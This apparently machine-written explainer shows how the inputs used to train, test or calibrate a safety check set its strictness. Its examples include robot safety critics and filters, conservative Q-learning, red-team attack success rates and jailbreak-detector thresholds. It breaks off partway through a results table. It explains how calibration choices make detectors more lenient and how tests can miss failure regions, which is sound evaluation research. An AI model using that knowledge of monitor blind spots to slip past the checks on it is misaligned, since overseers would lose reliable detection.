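# How the choice of sampling distribution sets the caution of a learned safety check

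## What is a learned safety check, and where do its test inputs come from?

A learned safety check is a trained model, or a measured rate, that people use to decide whether an action, an input or a whole system is safe enough. A walking robot may have a check that overrides steps likely to end in a fall. A company may test a chatbot before release by sending it a few thousand harmful requests and counting how many it fulfils. Another check may flag suspicious messages before they reach the chatbot. People choose the situations the robot's check learns from, the requests in the company's test, and the messages used to set the threshold for flagging. Those choices partly determine how cautious each check is. Two teams that test the same chatbot on differently drawn inputs can report failure rates that differ by a factor of more than 100.

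### Robots, red teams and classifiers

The robot's check often has two parts. A *safety critic* is a learned function that estimates the probability of failure after taking an action in a given state. A *safety filter* uses the critic to replace a controller's proposed action when that action looks unsafe. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, built both for a simulated four-legged robot. They point out that failures usually build over several steps as the robot enters unfamiliar states. Their critic therefore predicts whether the robot will still be walking a set number of steps ahead, learning from simulated runs whose outcome is known. Their filter then changes the action as little as it can while improving the predicted safety.

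Other filters accept or reject each proposed action. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), an action passes through unchanged if the critic accepts it. Otherwise, the filter searches for the closest action the critic would accept, and if the search fails, a backup policy (a learned rule for choosing actions) takes over. When the filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) rejects an action, it samples several alternatives from the backup policy, adds random variations on the original proposal to the candidates, and uses the candidate closest to that proposal that passes.

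Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. The usual summary of the results is the attack success rate, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats this rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. The rate counts goals rather than attacks, so a tester may make many attempts at one goal, such as getting help with a phishing website, before recording one success. The underlying probability depends on which responses count as success, the distribution of goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. A rate becomes a check when someone acts on it, for instance by refusing to release any system that scores above 2%.

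A spam filter is a classifier with a threshold. It scores each message and diverts those whose score passes a cutoff. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studies jailbreak detectors, which apply a cutoff in the same way. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a language model past its safety training. Most of these detectors compute their scores from the model's internal activity rather than the wording of the prompt.

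### Probe, target and strictness

The *probe distribution* is the distribution from which developers draw the inputs that train, test or calibrate a check. The *target distribution* is the distribution of inputs they want to make a claim about, usually those the check will receive in use. For the four-legged robot, the probe inputs might be simulated walks over flat ground, and the target inputs might be real walks over gravel. For the chatbot, the probe inputs might come from a public list of harmful requests, and the target inputs might be the requests users send next month.

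The inputs a check receives in use can also change in response to the check. The robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* train with the filter switched on, and their policies learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides, so the actions that reach the filter in use depend partly on the filter. People who attack chatbots also adapt, so their prompts may depend partly on which earlier ones were refused.

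A check's *strictness* is how readily it blocks or reports danger, and this affects how often it makes two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a warning about something harmless, and a *miss* is a failure to catch something harmful. A robot's filter raises a false alarm when it overrides a step that would have gone fine, and it misses when it allows a step that ends in a fall. When a system's red-team rate must stay under a limit for release, a false alarm holds back a system that would have done little harm in use, and a miss clears one that goes on to do a lot. For a classifier, the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and the *true-positive rate* is the share of harmful inputs it flags. A check can be too strict to be useful, like a detector that never misses anything because it flags every message.

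### One system, three failure rates

Suppose a chatbot fails on 20% of attack prompts and 0.1% of ordinary ones. Its developers test it on a set that is half attacks, so its measured failure rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.1%, or about 10%. They then release it to two groups of users. Attacks make up 5% of the first group's prompts and 0.5% of the second's.

| Share of attacks | Failures on attacks, as a share of all prompts | Failures on ordinary prompts, as a share of all prompts | Overall failure rate |
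| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (the test) | 10% | 0.05% | about 10% |
| 5% (first group) | 1% | 0.095% | about 1.1% |
| 0.5% (second group) | 0.1% | 0.0995% | about 0.2% |

With a release limit of 2%, the same chatbot fails the test but would pass comfortably on either group's actual traffic. Attacks cause nearly all the failures in the test, while ordinary prompts cause about half of those in the second group. A developer who worked only on the failures seen in testing would not address that half.

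The general rule behind the table takes one line. Write *Q* for the probe distribution, *P* for the target distribution, and *h*(*x*) for a failure indicator that equals 1 if the system fails on input *x* and 0 if it doesn't. The average of *h* under a distribution is the failure rate under that distribution. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[h(x)] = \sum_x P(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x) = \mathbb{E}_{Q}\!\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x)\right].$$

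The *density ratio*, *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), is how many times as likely an input is under the target distribution as under the probe distribution. By the identity, the failure rate in use equals the average failure in testing when each test result is weighted by its density ratio. For the first group of users, attacks are a tenth as common as in the test (5% against 50%), so they get a weight of 0.1. Ordinary prompts are 1.9 times as common (95% against 50%), so they get a weight of 1.9. The weighted test result is 0.5 × 0.1 × 20% + 0.5 × 1.9 × 0.1%, which again comes to about 1.1%. Importance sampling is the practical method based on this identity, and its estimates become unstable when a few inputs have very large weights.

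The identity holds only if the probe distribution covers every input that the target does. Where *Q*(*x*) is zero and *P*(*x*) isn't, the ratio is undefined, and no weighting can recover failures on inputs that the test never contained. If the developers had tested only on attacks, they would have learned nothing about the 0.1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the extreme case, in which all of a system's failures lie in one region of inputs that the test almost never samples but that makes up nearly all of real use. We should then expect the test to find no failures, even though the system fails nearly every time in use. Without some assumption linking the two distributions, a clean result on *Q* puts no upper limit on the failure rate under *P*.

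The same gap affects robots. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a filter for a robot playing Jenga, and acknowledges that a learned filter can take random or overconfident actions, or even make a dangerous situation worse. One cause is *out-of-distribution* input, which is rare in or absent from the training data. To address this, the filter halts the robot when the model's uncertainty stays too high even for the backup action.

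The chatbot example is also simpler than real testing. It treats "attack" as a single category with a fixed 20% failure rate, so only each category's share of the inputs needs correcting. In practice, the attacks in a test may be much harder than the ones users send. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, reports refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Automated attackers produced these prompts under instructions to break earlier models, and those earlier models score lower on them. OpenAI says that this is expected and that the scores don't represent performance on real traffic.

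Two other OpenAI documents give both a hard-prompt result and an ordinary-traffic estimate for the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.822 for avoiding disallowed output on deliberately difficult conversations about harassment, which means it failed on about 18% of them. The card also estimates that the model would break the harassment policy in about 0.056% of conversation turns on a sample resembling everyday use. The failure rate on the difficult conversations is roughly 300 times that estimate. For sexual content, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 5% of hard prompts and forecasts violations in 0.07% of turns in use, a factor of about 75.

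These factors are rough. OpenAI described the GPT-5.5 traffic estimate as experimental, and the hard-prompt tests and the traffic estimates may label failures slightly differently. But that seems unlikely to produce a factor of 300, and OpenAI says it built the hard set around cases that its existing models were handling badly. The two factors also differ by a factor of about four, so a single number is unlikely to convert hard-prompt scores into rates in use.

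People in machine learning often use "sampling distribution" to mean the distribution they sample from, which here is the probe distribution, while statisticians use it to mean the distribution of an estimate over repeated samples. If the developers repeated their half-attacks test many times with 1,000 fresh prompts each time, the results would mostly land between 8% and 12%, and that spread is the sampling distribution in the statistician's sense. A larger test would narrow the spread around 10% but would not move its center toward 1.1%, so a narrow confidence interval is not evidence that the test used the right prompts.

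### Training, testing and calibration

The choice of inputs can act at three points, and the effects are different enough that it's worth keeping them apart.

The choice of probe distribution changes the function a model learns, because training reduces the model's average error over that distribution. Real models have limited data, so they tend to fit common inputs well and rare ones less closely. No data constrain their output on inputs that never appear. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the choice would often matter little, because the model could fit every input the distribution covers, common or rare.

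The filter in *FAITH* (2026), a paper on safety filters for high-dimensional systems, is a network that takes a state and a proposed action and returns a corrected action. Its training objective rewards staying close to the proposal and satisfying the critic, with the weight on the critic rising during training. The states and proposals come from a distribution ν, and the network approximates the ideal correction over ν. If ν consisted mostly of gentle movements, the network would train on few violent ones. The filter's strictness therefore depends on a safety margin δ, which engineers can raise or lower, and, much less obviously, on ν. Some designers also make the critic pessimistic on purpose. The one in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) overestimates the probability of catastrophic failure, using tools from conservative Q-learning, a training method that makes estimates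 pessimistic on chosen actions.

In testing, the reported number can change while the model stays the same, as happened with the chatbot. Kaur makes this point about harm rates in general, noting that an observed rate depends not only on the model but also on the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model (the assumptions about who attacks and how) and the way the evaluators sample.

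In calibration, the choice of sampling distribution changes the detector's threshold. In the standard procedure, as Tehabsim and colleagues describe it, the developer picks a false-positive budget α, say 5%, and collects a *calibration set* of harmless prompts. The detector scores these prompts, and the developer sets the threshold so that a share α of them scores above it. With 200 calibration prompts and a 5% budget, ten harmless prompts score above the threshold. The detector then flags any new prompt whose score exceeds that threshold.

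If the calibration prompts are questions about cooking and spelling, they get low scores, so the threshold is low and the detector is strict. It catches more attacks but also flags many harmless prompts that sound alarming. If the developer instead calibrates on questions from nurses about overdoses and from locksmiths about breaking in, the scores are higher, the threshold rises, and the detector is more lenient. Using harsher but still harmless prompts for calibration therefore makes a detector more permissive, whereas using harsher prompts for testing makes a system look more dangerous. When a team says it used difficult data, readers need to know at which stage it did so.

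Many detectors also depend on *reference data*, examples of safe and unsafe prompts that they use to construct the score. Tehabsim and colleagues separate these from the calibration data. A new calibration set changes only the cutoff, whereas a new reference set can change the scores and therefore the cutoff, so reference data belong with the training data. In some of the detectors they tested, Dolly, a public collection of instructions, serves as both reference and calibration data.

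If a test used the wrong mix of prompts, developers can reweight its results, provided it covered the right prompts. They can reset a badly placed cutoff with a fresh set of harmless prompts. But a function that learned from the wrong inputs generally needs retraining.

### Why the choice goes unnoticed

Readers can overlook the probe distribution even when nobody is hiding it. In a formula it may be one letter under an average, like the ν in *FAITH*. In a results table it's usually the name of a dataset, which can mislead. For example, OpenAI calls its hard evaluation set "Production Benchmarks", which a hurried reader could mistake for a sample of production traffic. The conversations do derive from production data, but OpenAI selected them for difficulty. It explains this in the text above the table, so people who copy only the scores leave the warning out.

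Software defaults are even harder to spot. In the released code for MTK, one of the jailbreak detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues examined, a single random seed determines the reference prompts, the sample of attack prompts for the evaluation, and the random part of the model that produces the scores. Anyone who runs the code with the supplied seed makes all three choices at once, probably without thinking of them as choices. Tehabsim and colleagues warn that treating such data choices as incidental can hide differences that matter for security.

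Published descriptions often don't supply the missing information. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the jailbreaking literature and found that definitions of the attack success rate were frequently ambiguous and that the accompanying code often left out the computation. Kaur looked at nine public safety disclosures for leading AI models and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

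## How do the actions sampled in training set the caution of a safety estimate?

With *offline reinforcement learning*, a safety critic can learn from a fixed record of past behaviour, such as a robot's logs, without trying anything new. This suits safety work because the critic can learn about falling without the robot having to fall again. But the record contains only the actions an earlier controller took, and the critic must score whatever a new controller proposes. For actions outside the record, the score depends on how the network extrapolates and on how its designers correct for that. One well-known correction draws extra actions during training and adjusts the critic's scores for them, so the designers have to choose a distribution to draw from.

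### Why untried actions look too good

Most of the research concerns rewards rather than failures. In that work, the critic is a *Q-function*, *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and following a given policy afterwards. (This *Q* is unrelated to the probe distribution *Q* used earlier.) Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, perhaps 0.99. From a recorded step, the training program computes a target called the *backup*, which is the reward received plus γ times the current estimate for the next state. It then moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) toward the backup.

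Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain why learning from a fixed record can lead a program to overestimate values. To value the next state, the program lets the new policy choose an action there. If that action is absent from the record, no training step has compared its value with an outcome, so the value may be wrong. These errors don't average out, because training also steers the policy toward actions with high values, and so it tends to pick actions whose values are too high.

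Suppose ten untried actions each have a true value of 1, and each estimate is off by a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 1.41. The policy picks the action with that estimate, which is then used in the backup for the previous state, and the error spreads from there to earlier states. A robot that could act would try the action, receive 1, and correct the estimate, but a robot learning from a fixed record can't do this.

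Kumar and colleagues found that the errors can be very large on records from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Even when they took the common precaution of training several Q-functions, in this case 20, and using the lowest estimate, the predicted value exceeded the true one by about 24,000 on a record that mixed mediocre and expert runs. A policy trained on that record with their own method collected a total reward of about 3,600 in a whole run.

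A large record doesn't necessarily help if it is narrow. Kumar and colleagues trained an earlier method, which keeps the new policy close to the data, on runs from a single expert. They compared the values it gave the recorded actions with the highest value it gave to any of several uniformly random actions. The best random action scored higher than the expert's, the gap widened during training, and the policy eventually got worse.

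A controller that searches for actions with low failure estimates will tend to find untried ones whose risk the safety critic underestimates, so it may choose unsafe actions.

### Pushing values down and up

Conservative Q-learning, proposed by Kumar and colleagues, adds a term to the training objective. At each recorded state, the program draws actions from a chosen distribution μ, which is the probe distribution here, and lowers their values. It also raises the values of the recorded actions while still fitting those values to the backup.

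Take a single state. Write β(*a*) for the *behaviour policy*, the policy that produced the record, *B*(*a*) for the backup, and α for the strength of the penalty. The program minimises

$$\alpha\left(\sum_a \mu(a)\,Q(a)-\sum_a \beta(a)\,Q(a)\right)+\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \beta(a)\,\bigl(Q(a)-B(a)\bigr)^2 .$$

If *Q* is a table with a separate entry for each action, and *B* stays fixed, each entry has its own solution. Setting the derivative with respect to *Q*(*a*) to zero gives

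$$\alpha\,\bigl(\mu(a)-\beta(a)\bigr)+\beta(a)\,\bigl(Q(a)-B(a)\bigr)=0,$$

and dividing by β(*a*) gives

$$Q(a)=B(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\beta(a)}-1\right).$$

The fraction is the density ratio of μ to the behaviour policy β. An action that μ produces three times as often as β loses 2α in value. The penalty raises the value of an action that μ produces half as often, by α/2. These changes cancel when averaged over the recorded actions, because μ(*a*) and β(*a*) both sum to 1. The term therefore shifts value between actions, with μ determining which ones gain or lose and α scaling the changes.

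The solution requires every action to have a nonzero probability under β, which Kumar and colleagues assume for simplicity. If μ produces an action that never appears in the record, the squared term vanishes and the action's table entry can fall without limit. A neural network is less prone to this because changing its output for one action also changes it for similar actions. A program can also clamp the values to a fixed range.

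### The same penalty on failure estimates

A cautious reward estimate is too low, but a cautious failure estimate is too high. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* therefore reverses the sign of the penalty. Its critic pushes failure estimates up on actions drawn from μ and down on recorded ones, so the solution becomes

$$Q_C(a)=B(a)+\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\beta(a)}-1\right),$$

where *B*(*a*) is now a backup for the probability of failure. The paper takes μ to be the current policy. Its record is a replay buffer, a store of experience that grows as the robot explores, so the setting isn't purely offline. Designers can start the buffer with offline data, though, and the formula is the same.

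Suppose a robot in some state can take a short step, take a long step or jump. These actions make up 70%, 25% and 5% of the record, respectively. The backup is 0.04 for each action, α is 0.05, and the check blocks any action whose estimate is above 0.10. The table compares a uniform μ, which gives each action a probability of one third, with a μ equal to the current policy.

| Action | Share of the record | Estimate with uniform μ | Share under the current policy | Estimate with μ = current policy |
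| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short step | 0.70 | 0.014 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| Long step | 0.25 | 0.057 | 0.75 | **0.140** |
| Jump | 0.05 | **0.323** | 0.05 | 0.040 |

Uniform sampling produces the jump 6.67 times as often as the record does, so the jump's estimate is 0.04 + 0.05 × 5.67, or about 0.323. The check blocks the jump and allows the long step, but does the reverse when μ equals the current policy. The two checks give different results for two of the three actions, even though the record, the backup, α and the threshold are the same in both columns.

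Uniform sampling makes sense because it raises the estimate for actions that are rare in the record, where the critic has the least evidence. Sampling from the current policy is also reasonable, since it raises the estimate for actions the controller now takes more often than they appear in the record. Here the controller has tripled its use of long steps, so a mistake about them would matter a great deal. It jumps no more often than before, so the estimate for jumping stays at 0.04, no matter how little evidence supports it.

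The penalty can also make a check laxer. For example, μ may still be uniform when the policy almost always takes short steps, with shares of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The average estimate under the policy is then 0.98 × 0.014 + 0.01 × 0.057 + 0.01 × 0.323, or about 0.017, compared with 0.040 before the penalty. The penalty was added for caution, but it has cut the reported risk by 0.023, more than half. If μ had been equal to this policy, the average would have risen by about 0.019 instead.

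Uniform sampling has this effect when a policy concentrates on actions that are already common in the record. This happens fairly often, since policies trained on a record tend to imitate its most frequent actions.

These figures cover one update with the backup fixed. In full training, the backups for earlier states use the shifted estimates for later ones, so the changes accumulate. If every state had the same average shift and the run never ended, a discount factor of 0.99 would multiply that shift by 100. A failure estimate can't sensibly move that far, and *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* caps its estimates at 1. The example indicates which actions a penalty makes look riskier, but it is a poor guide to the size of the changes in a trained network.

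### What the theorems guarantee

For rewards, the main guarantee in Kumar and colleagues concerns an average. If μ equals the policy π under evaluation, the policy's average estimated value is no higher than its true value. The reason is visible in the formula. The average reduction under π is α times

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}-1\right)=\sum_a\frac{\bigl(\pi(a)-\beta(a)\bigr)^2}{\beta(a)},$$

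which can't be negative, and is zero only when the policy matches the record. Reversing the sign gives a safety critic whose average failure estimate is no lower than the truth.

The theorem gives no such bound for individual actions. With μ equal to the current policy, the short step's estimate in the table is 0.004, a tenth of its backup. The lack of a bound for each action matters more for a safety filter than for the reward problem the method was built for. An average may be enough to compare two policies, but a filter decides about one proposed action at a time, and the bound allows estimates that are too low for some actions as long as they are sufficiently too high for others.

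Designers can get a bound for every action by dropping the part of the term that pushes up recorded values. Each reward estimate then falls by αμ/β, which makes the estimates more pessimistic. On a Hopper record from a mediocre policy, this version underestimated the learned policy's value by about 157, compared with 7 for the full method. The policies trained with it also collected less reward, 1,028 per run compared with 1,866. On the record that mixed mediocre and expert runs, the two versions' returns were almost the same.

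With limited data, both guarantees hold with high probability, provided α is large enough to outweigh sampling error. The α required for the average bound falls as the record grows, but rises as the policy gets closer to the record, because the penalty then shrinks. Kumar and colleagues prove results for tables, linear models and some neural networks, and leave deep networks in general to future work.

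*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* includes a theorem for keeping each new policy's failure probability under a chosen limit during training. The theorem requires the critic's average overestimate to exceed an amount that depends on the discount factor and on how far each update may move the policy. With the paper's settings (a discount factor of 0.99 and an update limit of 0.01), that amount is about 28. But the critic estimates a probability, so its overestimate can't exceed 1. The theorem in this form therefore offers no assurance at those settings, though it assumes the worst case for one quantity, and actual training may be far from that case.

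The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental. In five simulated tasks, including walking with a four-legged robot and pushing a block with a robot arm, it reduced catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Some failures still occurred when the researchers set the permitted failure rate to zero. They attribute these mostly to the critic's errors early in training.

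### Which actions to draw, and how many

In the full version of conservative Q-learning, the program recomputes μ throughout training. At each stage, μ is the distribution that makes the penalty largest, subject to a term that keeps it near a prior distribution ρ. The solution is

$$\mu(a)\propto\rho(a)\,\exp\bigl(Q(a)\bigr),$$

so the penalty concentrates on the actions that currently look best. With a uniform prior, the part that pushes values down becomes log Σ exp *Q*(*a*), a *soft maximum*. For three actions with values of 1, 2 and 5, the soft maximum is about 5.07, and μ puts 94% of its weight on the best-rated action. Another variant uses the previous version of the policy as the prior, which keeps the draws close to what the policy already does. (A third, related to distributionally robust optimisation, penalises the spread of values across actions.)

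The choice of prior had large effects on performance. On three simulated movement tasks, the uniform prior led to between 51% and 81% more reward than the previous-policy prior. In a medium-sized maze, it scored 61.2 against 4.6. The previous-policy prior did better when a simulated robotic hand learned from human demonstrations to manipulate a pen, scoring 55.8 against 37.5. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to noise in estimating the soft maximum when actions have many dimensions. These results measure reward, so they don't show which prior gives more cautious estimates.

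The prior would probably matter even more in a safety critic that used this scheme. Returns can run into the hundreds, where exp(*Q*) outweighs almost any prior. But failure probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the exponential can change the relative weight of two actions by a factor of at most *e* (about 2.7), and the designers' choice of prior would largely determine μ.

With continuous actions, such as the torques on a robot's joints, the program can't add up exp(*Q*) over every action. Kumar and colleagues estimate the sum by importance sampling. At each state they draw ten actions uniformly and ten from the current policy, and divide each exp(*Q*) by the probability density of drawing that action.

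Ten draws can miss a small region of overrated actions. If the region covers 1% of the possible actions, ten uniform draws have about a 10% chance of hitting it, 30 draws about 26%, and 50 draws about 39%. A miss is much more likely when actions have many dimensions. The robotic hand has 24 degrees of freedom, so a region that spans half the range of each one contains only about one action in 17 million. Drawing actions from the policy helps if the policy has already moved toward the region, which is also when the error does the most damage.

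The number of draws also changes μ. If the program draws only one action each time, that action receives the whole penalty whatever its value, so on average the penalty follows the distribution of the draws. As the number of draws grows very large, the weights approach the soft maximum, and nearly all the penalty falls on the best-rated actions. Ten or 50 draws give a μ between these two extremes. If μ were fixed, extra draws would only make the average less noisy.

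Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested the number of sampled actions directly in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Their version draws actions from a uniform distribution, the policy at the current state, and the policy at the next state. They tried 10, 30 and 50 actions from each, for totals of 30, 90 and 150. The best configuration used 50 from each and raised the total score on a set of simulated movement tasks from 698.5 to 731.9, about 5%. It also used a different learning rate and a different activation function (the nonlinear step inside the network), so the extra draws account for only part of the gain. Kang and colleagues list the number of draws among the settings that contributed significantly. They again measured reward, so their results don't show how the number of draws affects a safety check's false alarms and misses.

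### Sampling again when the check runs

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* also samples actions while the robot is operating. The program draws an action from the current policy and executes it if its failure estimate is within a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times. If every estimate exceeds the threshold, it executes the action with the lowest one.

How redrawing changes the robot's behavior depends on the μ used in training. The earlier policy takes short steps with probability 0.20, long steps with probability 0.75 and jumps with probability 0.05. If the critic trained with uniform μ, the check blocks jumps, and after redrawing the robot takes short steps 21% of the time and long steps 79%. If the critic trained with μ equal to the policy, the check blocks long steps. The remaining probability is 0.20 for short steps and 0.05 for jumps, so after redrawing the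 robot takes short steps 80% of the time and jumps 20%. It then jumps four times as often as it would without the check, even though jumps have the least training data.

Redrawing can also fail to find an alternative. If the policy puts 98% of its probability on a blocked action, all 100 draws will produce that action about 13% of the time, and the robot will then execute it. The more probability a policy puts on one action, the harder it is to override this way. The 2026 language-conditioned filter has a separate backup policy, so it depends less on the variety of the controller's own actions.

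The executed actions go into the replay buffer, which changes β. As a blocked action becomes rarer in the buffer, its density ratio and failure estimate rise, unless the policy learns to propose it less often, which training encourages. But if the critic was wrong to block the action, the robot collects little evidence that would correct the critic.

The fallback may also help to explain why changing α made little difference. The researchers found "nearly same performance" with values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5, although the formula makes the penalty 100 times as large at 5 as at 0.05. The method's threshold is (1 − discount factor) × (permitted failure rate − recent failure rate). With a permitted rate of 3% and a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is at most 0.0003. When more than 3% of recent runs have failed, it is negative, and no genuine probability can pass, whatever the value of α.

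In that situation the filter picks the lowest estimate among its draws, so only the order of the estimates matters. In the three-action example, where the backups are equal, changing μ changes the order, but changing α never does. According to the paper, a much larger α could also stop the robot from acting at all if the program kept redrawing without limit, which is one reason for the cap of 100.

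### Penalising only unfamiliar actions

Later researchers argued that conservative Q-learning penalises too much, including actions that the critic can judge well. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give sampled actions a target instead of pushing their values down indefinitely. They train a model to imitate the behaviour policy, draw *N* actions from it, and take the highest value among them. That becomes the target for actions drawn from the new policy. An untried action can then look about as good as the best familiar one, but not much better. (Their paper writes μ for the behaviour policy, the reverse of its use here.)

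A smaller *N* makes this method more conservative, because the highest of a few values tends to be lower than the highest of many. If values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the highest of two would average 0.67 and the highest of ten 0.91. In conservative Q-learning, however, extra draws make the program more likely to find and penalise an overrated action, so the same number of samples can be strict in one method and lax in another.

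*N* made little difference on the two records where Lyu and colleagues varied it. The relative weight given to fitting recorded and sampled actions mattered much more, and values collapsed when the sampled actions had half the weight or more. Over 15 records the method averaged 79.2, on a scale where 100 is expert performance, compared with 67.3 for conservative Q-learning. However, the method's guarantee against overestimation is loose. If the imitation model differs from the true behaviour policy by 0.05 in total variation (a distance between distributions that runs from 0 to 1), the bound with ten draws still allows an error of 65% of the largest possible return.

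The mild approach would also work poorly in a safety check with a threshold. With the sign reversed, an untried action would receive roughly the lowest failure estimate among *N* familiar ones. This would stop a controller from preferring the untried action, but the check would still pass it whenever the safest familiar action passes, even if nobody knows what the untried action does.

Shimizu, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning*, keep the downward push but restrict where it applies. They reason that neural networks interpolate well between nearby examples but extrapolate badly. Their μ is the current policy limited to actions at least a set distance from any recorded action, so closer actions are not penalized. In theory, no action's estimate then exceeds its true value by more than ε. But the proof assumes that the error is at most ε for all the nearby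 actions, so the guarantee for those actions depends on that assumption. The proof also assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, which is a simplified setting.

Measuring the distance to every recorded action would take too long, so Shimizu and colleagues train a network to reconstruct recorded actions and treat a large reconstruction error as a sign of unfamiliarity. They set the cutoff at the average error on the record. If the errors are spread symmetrically around their average, about half of the recorded actions would themselves count as unfamiliar. With exact distances, the rule would block nothing in the three-action example, because all three actions appear in the record, so none is distant and every estimate stays at 0.04. The rule would treat a jump that makes up 5% of the record as just as familiar as a short step that makes up 70%.

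Conservative control barrier functions apply the sampled penalty to another kind of robot filter. The 2025 filter for a Jenga-playing robot uses the model's uncertainty instead, so its designers don't have to choose a μ for the penalty. But they still have to set a limit on uncertainty, and that limit depends on the data they use to set it.

### Tuning α and choosing μ

A check's caution depends on μ as well as on α, the setting that researchers usually report and treat as controlling caution. In the three-action example with uniform μ, the check blocks the jump once α exceeds about 0.011. It also blocks the long step once α exceeds 0.18, but by then the jump's estimate is above 1 and can't be a probability. With μ equal to the current policy, the check blocks the long step once α exceeds 0.03, but no value of α makes it block the jump.

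The caution of the estimate still depends on μ when α is tuned automatically. In most of their experiments, Kumar and colleagues adjusted α automatically to keep the gap between the soft maximum and the average value of the recorded actions near a target. With a target of 2, α sometimes rose into the millions and the estimated values fell to about minus a million. On records of human demonstrations, a target of 10 sometimes let the estimates rise past a million, while a target of 5 kept them below the true values. The program measures the gap on actions drawn for the penalty, so drawing them from a different distribution would change α and the degree of caution, even with the same target.

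Papers often describe μ less clearly than α. The formula in the appendix of Kumar and colleagues draws actions from two sources, the uniform distribution and the policy at the current state. Kang and colleagues, who say they followed the official implementations closely, also draw from the policy at the next state. Someone who implemented the published formula would therefore train with a different μ from the one Kang and colleagues used, but could report the same α.

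## Does harsher sampling make a robot's safety filter safer?

Harsher sampling can make a safety filter much safer, but it can also leave a robot less safe than it would be with no filter. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) trained filters for a simulated swimming robot by drawing random actions and predicting where each would lead. Lowering the safety scores of the predicted states during training cut speeding violations by about 60%. Labelling all of those states unsafe raised violations to more than four times the unfiltered level.

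### What a control barrier function does

These filters use a *control barrier function*, which gives each state a score *B*. The score is zero or higher in states that the filter treats as safe, and negative elsewhere. For a robot near a wall, it could be the distance to the wall minus a safety margin. A simple version of the filter's rule is

$$\frac{dB}{dt}\ \ge\ -\gamma B,$$

where γ sets how fast the score may fall. If γ is 1 per second, a robot with a score of 2 may lose up to 2 per second, but a robot with a score of 0.1 may lose only 0.1 per second. At zero, the score may not fall at all. When the controller proposes an action that would break the rule, the filter substitutes the closest action that obeys it.

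If the score is accurate and some permitted action always exists, a robot that starts in the safe region stays there. When the score is below zero, the rule requires it to rise. So if the filter wrongly gives a state a negative score, it pushes the robot in whatever direction raises the score, rather than stopping it.

Engineers can write the score by hand for simple robots. For harder cases, such as a robot that sees through a camera, researchers train a network on recorded states labeled safe or unsafe. But a filter changes the robot's actions, so it can take the robot into states unlike the recorded ones, where the score may be wrong. Two training methods try to prevent this by sampling extra actions.

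### Lower scores or unsafe labels

The first method is the conservative control barrier function, which Tabbara and Sibai introduced. From each recorded safe state, the program draws actions uniformly and uses a learned model of the robot's motion to predict the next state for each one. It then lowers the scores of the predicted states by adding a penalty to the training objective:

$$w\,T\ln\sum_{v}\exp\!\left(\frac{B(x'_v)}{T}\right).$$

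*x'ᵥ* is the predicted state after action *v*, *w* is the weight of the penalty, and *T* is a temperature. This is the soft maximum from conservative Q-learning, applied to states. When *T* is low, the penalty falls mostly on the highest-scoring state. In the navigation tests *T* was 0.7, so a state that scored 0.2 higher than another received only about 1.33 times as much of the penalty. When the differences are that small, the uniform draw largely determines where the filter becomes cautious.

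Tabbara and Sibai left out the part of conservative Q-learning that raises the values of recorded examples. When they restored it in a navigation task, the average collision rate rose from 1.3% to 46.7%.

The second method is the in-distribution barrier function, which Castañeda and colleagues proposed in 2023. The program first trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions. It then draws random actions from each recorded state and computes each action's probability density under that policy. If the density is below a cutoff *p*, the state that action leads to joins the training data with an unsafe label. Raising *p* labels more states unsafe.

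Even a tiny cutoff can be strict. Suppose an action has two coordinates, each between −1 and 1, and the imitation policy is a bell curve around the centre with a standard deviation of 0.1. A cutoff of 0.1 labels the outcomes of about 92% of uniformly drawn actions as unsafe. A cutoff of 10⁻⁸, ten million times lower, still labels about 67% as unsafe. Densities also depend on the units and the number of coordinates, so the same cutoff *p* can be much stricter on one robot than on another.

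### What happened in the tests

Tabbara and Sibai tested both methods on robots that steer around an obstacle to a goal, and on two simulated robots, Swimmer and Hopper, that earn reward for moving forward but must respect a speed limit. They paired each filter with several controllers, and the table gives averages over those controllers. "Plain barrier" means a barrier trained without extra actions.

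| Filter | Collisions, navigation from images | Goals reached, navigation from images | Swimmer cost | Hopper cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29.0% | 95.0% | 1.49 | 0.74 |
| Plain barrier | 14.0% | 60.0% | 2.34 | 0.39 |
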